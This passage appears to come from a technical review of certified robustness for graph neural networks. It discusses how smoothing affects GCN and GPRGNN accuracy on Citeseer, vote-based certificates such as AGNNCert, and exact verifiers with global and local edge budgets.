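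This benefit may arise because the model mostly ignores the graph. The experiments use the largest connected part of Citeseer, which has about 2,100 nodes. At p₊ = 0.01, each node gains about 21 random neighbours on average and keeps fewer than two of its true ones. Hardly any useful structure survives, so a model does well in this test if it relies mainly on features. The ordinary GCN, which can't stop averaging over neighbours, falls from 72.0% without smoothing to 38.3% with it. GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD scores 71.2% with smoothing and loses only half a point when the certificate allows three added edges. Gosch and colleagues observe that, on Citeseer, its learned weights resemble those of a model trained on a graph whose edges carry no information.

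A smaller p₊ would test whether the models can be robust while still using the graph. Training the GCN on the same noise would also help, since its score may be low partly because its training included no such graphs.

### Certificates with wider sets

Some certificates cover several kinds of change together. Bojchevski and colleagues certified against combined changes to edges and features, with separate limits on additions and deletions for each, and got slightly weaker guarantees than for either alone. *AGNNCert* (2025) extends the set to new nodes and works with any graph neural network. It divides the graph into subgraphs, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. Adding an edge can change at most one vote, so a lead of 11 votes survives any five added edges. A new node with three edges can change three votes if the method divides the graph by edges, but only one if it divides the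 graph by nodes. This certificate is deterministic, though it too applies to the vote, not the original model. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also uses voting and tolerates up to 25 arbitrary edge changes in node classification, but its guarantee is for poisoning, so it can't serve as the lower bound for an evasion test.

Other recent work certifies the model itself and includes local budgets. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) defines a set with a global edge budget, a separate local budget for each node, and changes to node attributes. The half-degree rule fits this definition. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) handles added and deleted edges in networks of up to four layers, with global and local budgets of one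 to five flips.

These verifiers come closest to a certificate for the set that LR-BCD searches. GPRGNN would be harder to verify, because it gathers information from up to ten links away and the test attacker on Citeseer can flip dozens of links. A developer who wanted both an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy could start with a two-layer GCN, train it with LR-BCD at a budget of a few flips, and run both the attack and the verifier on each test node with the same global and local budgets.
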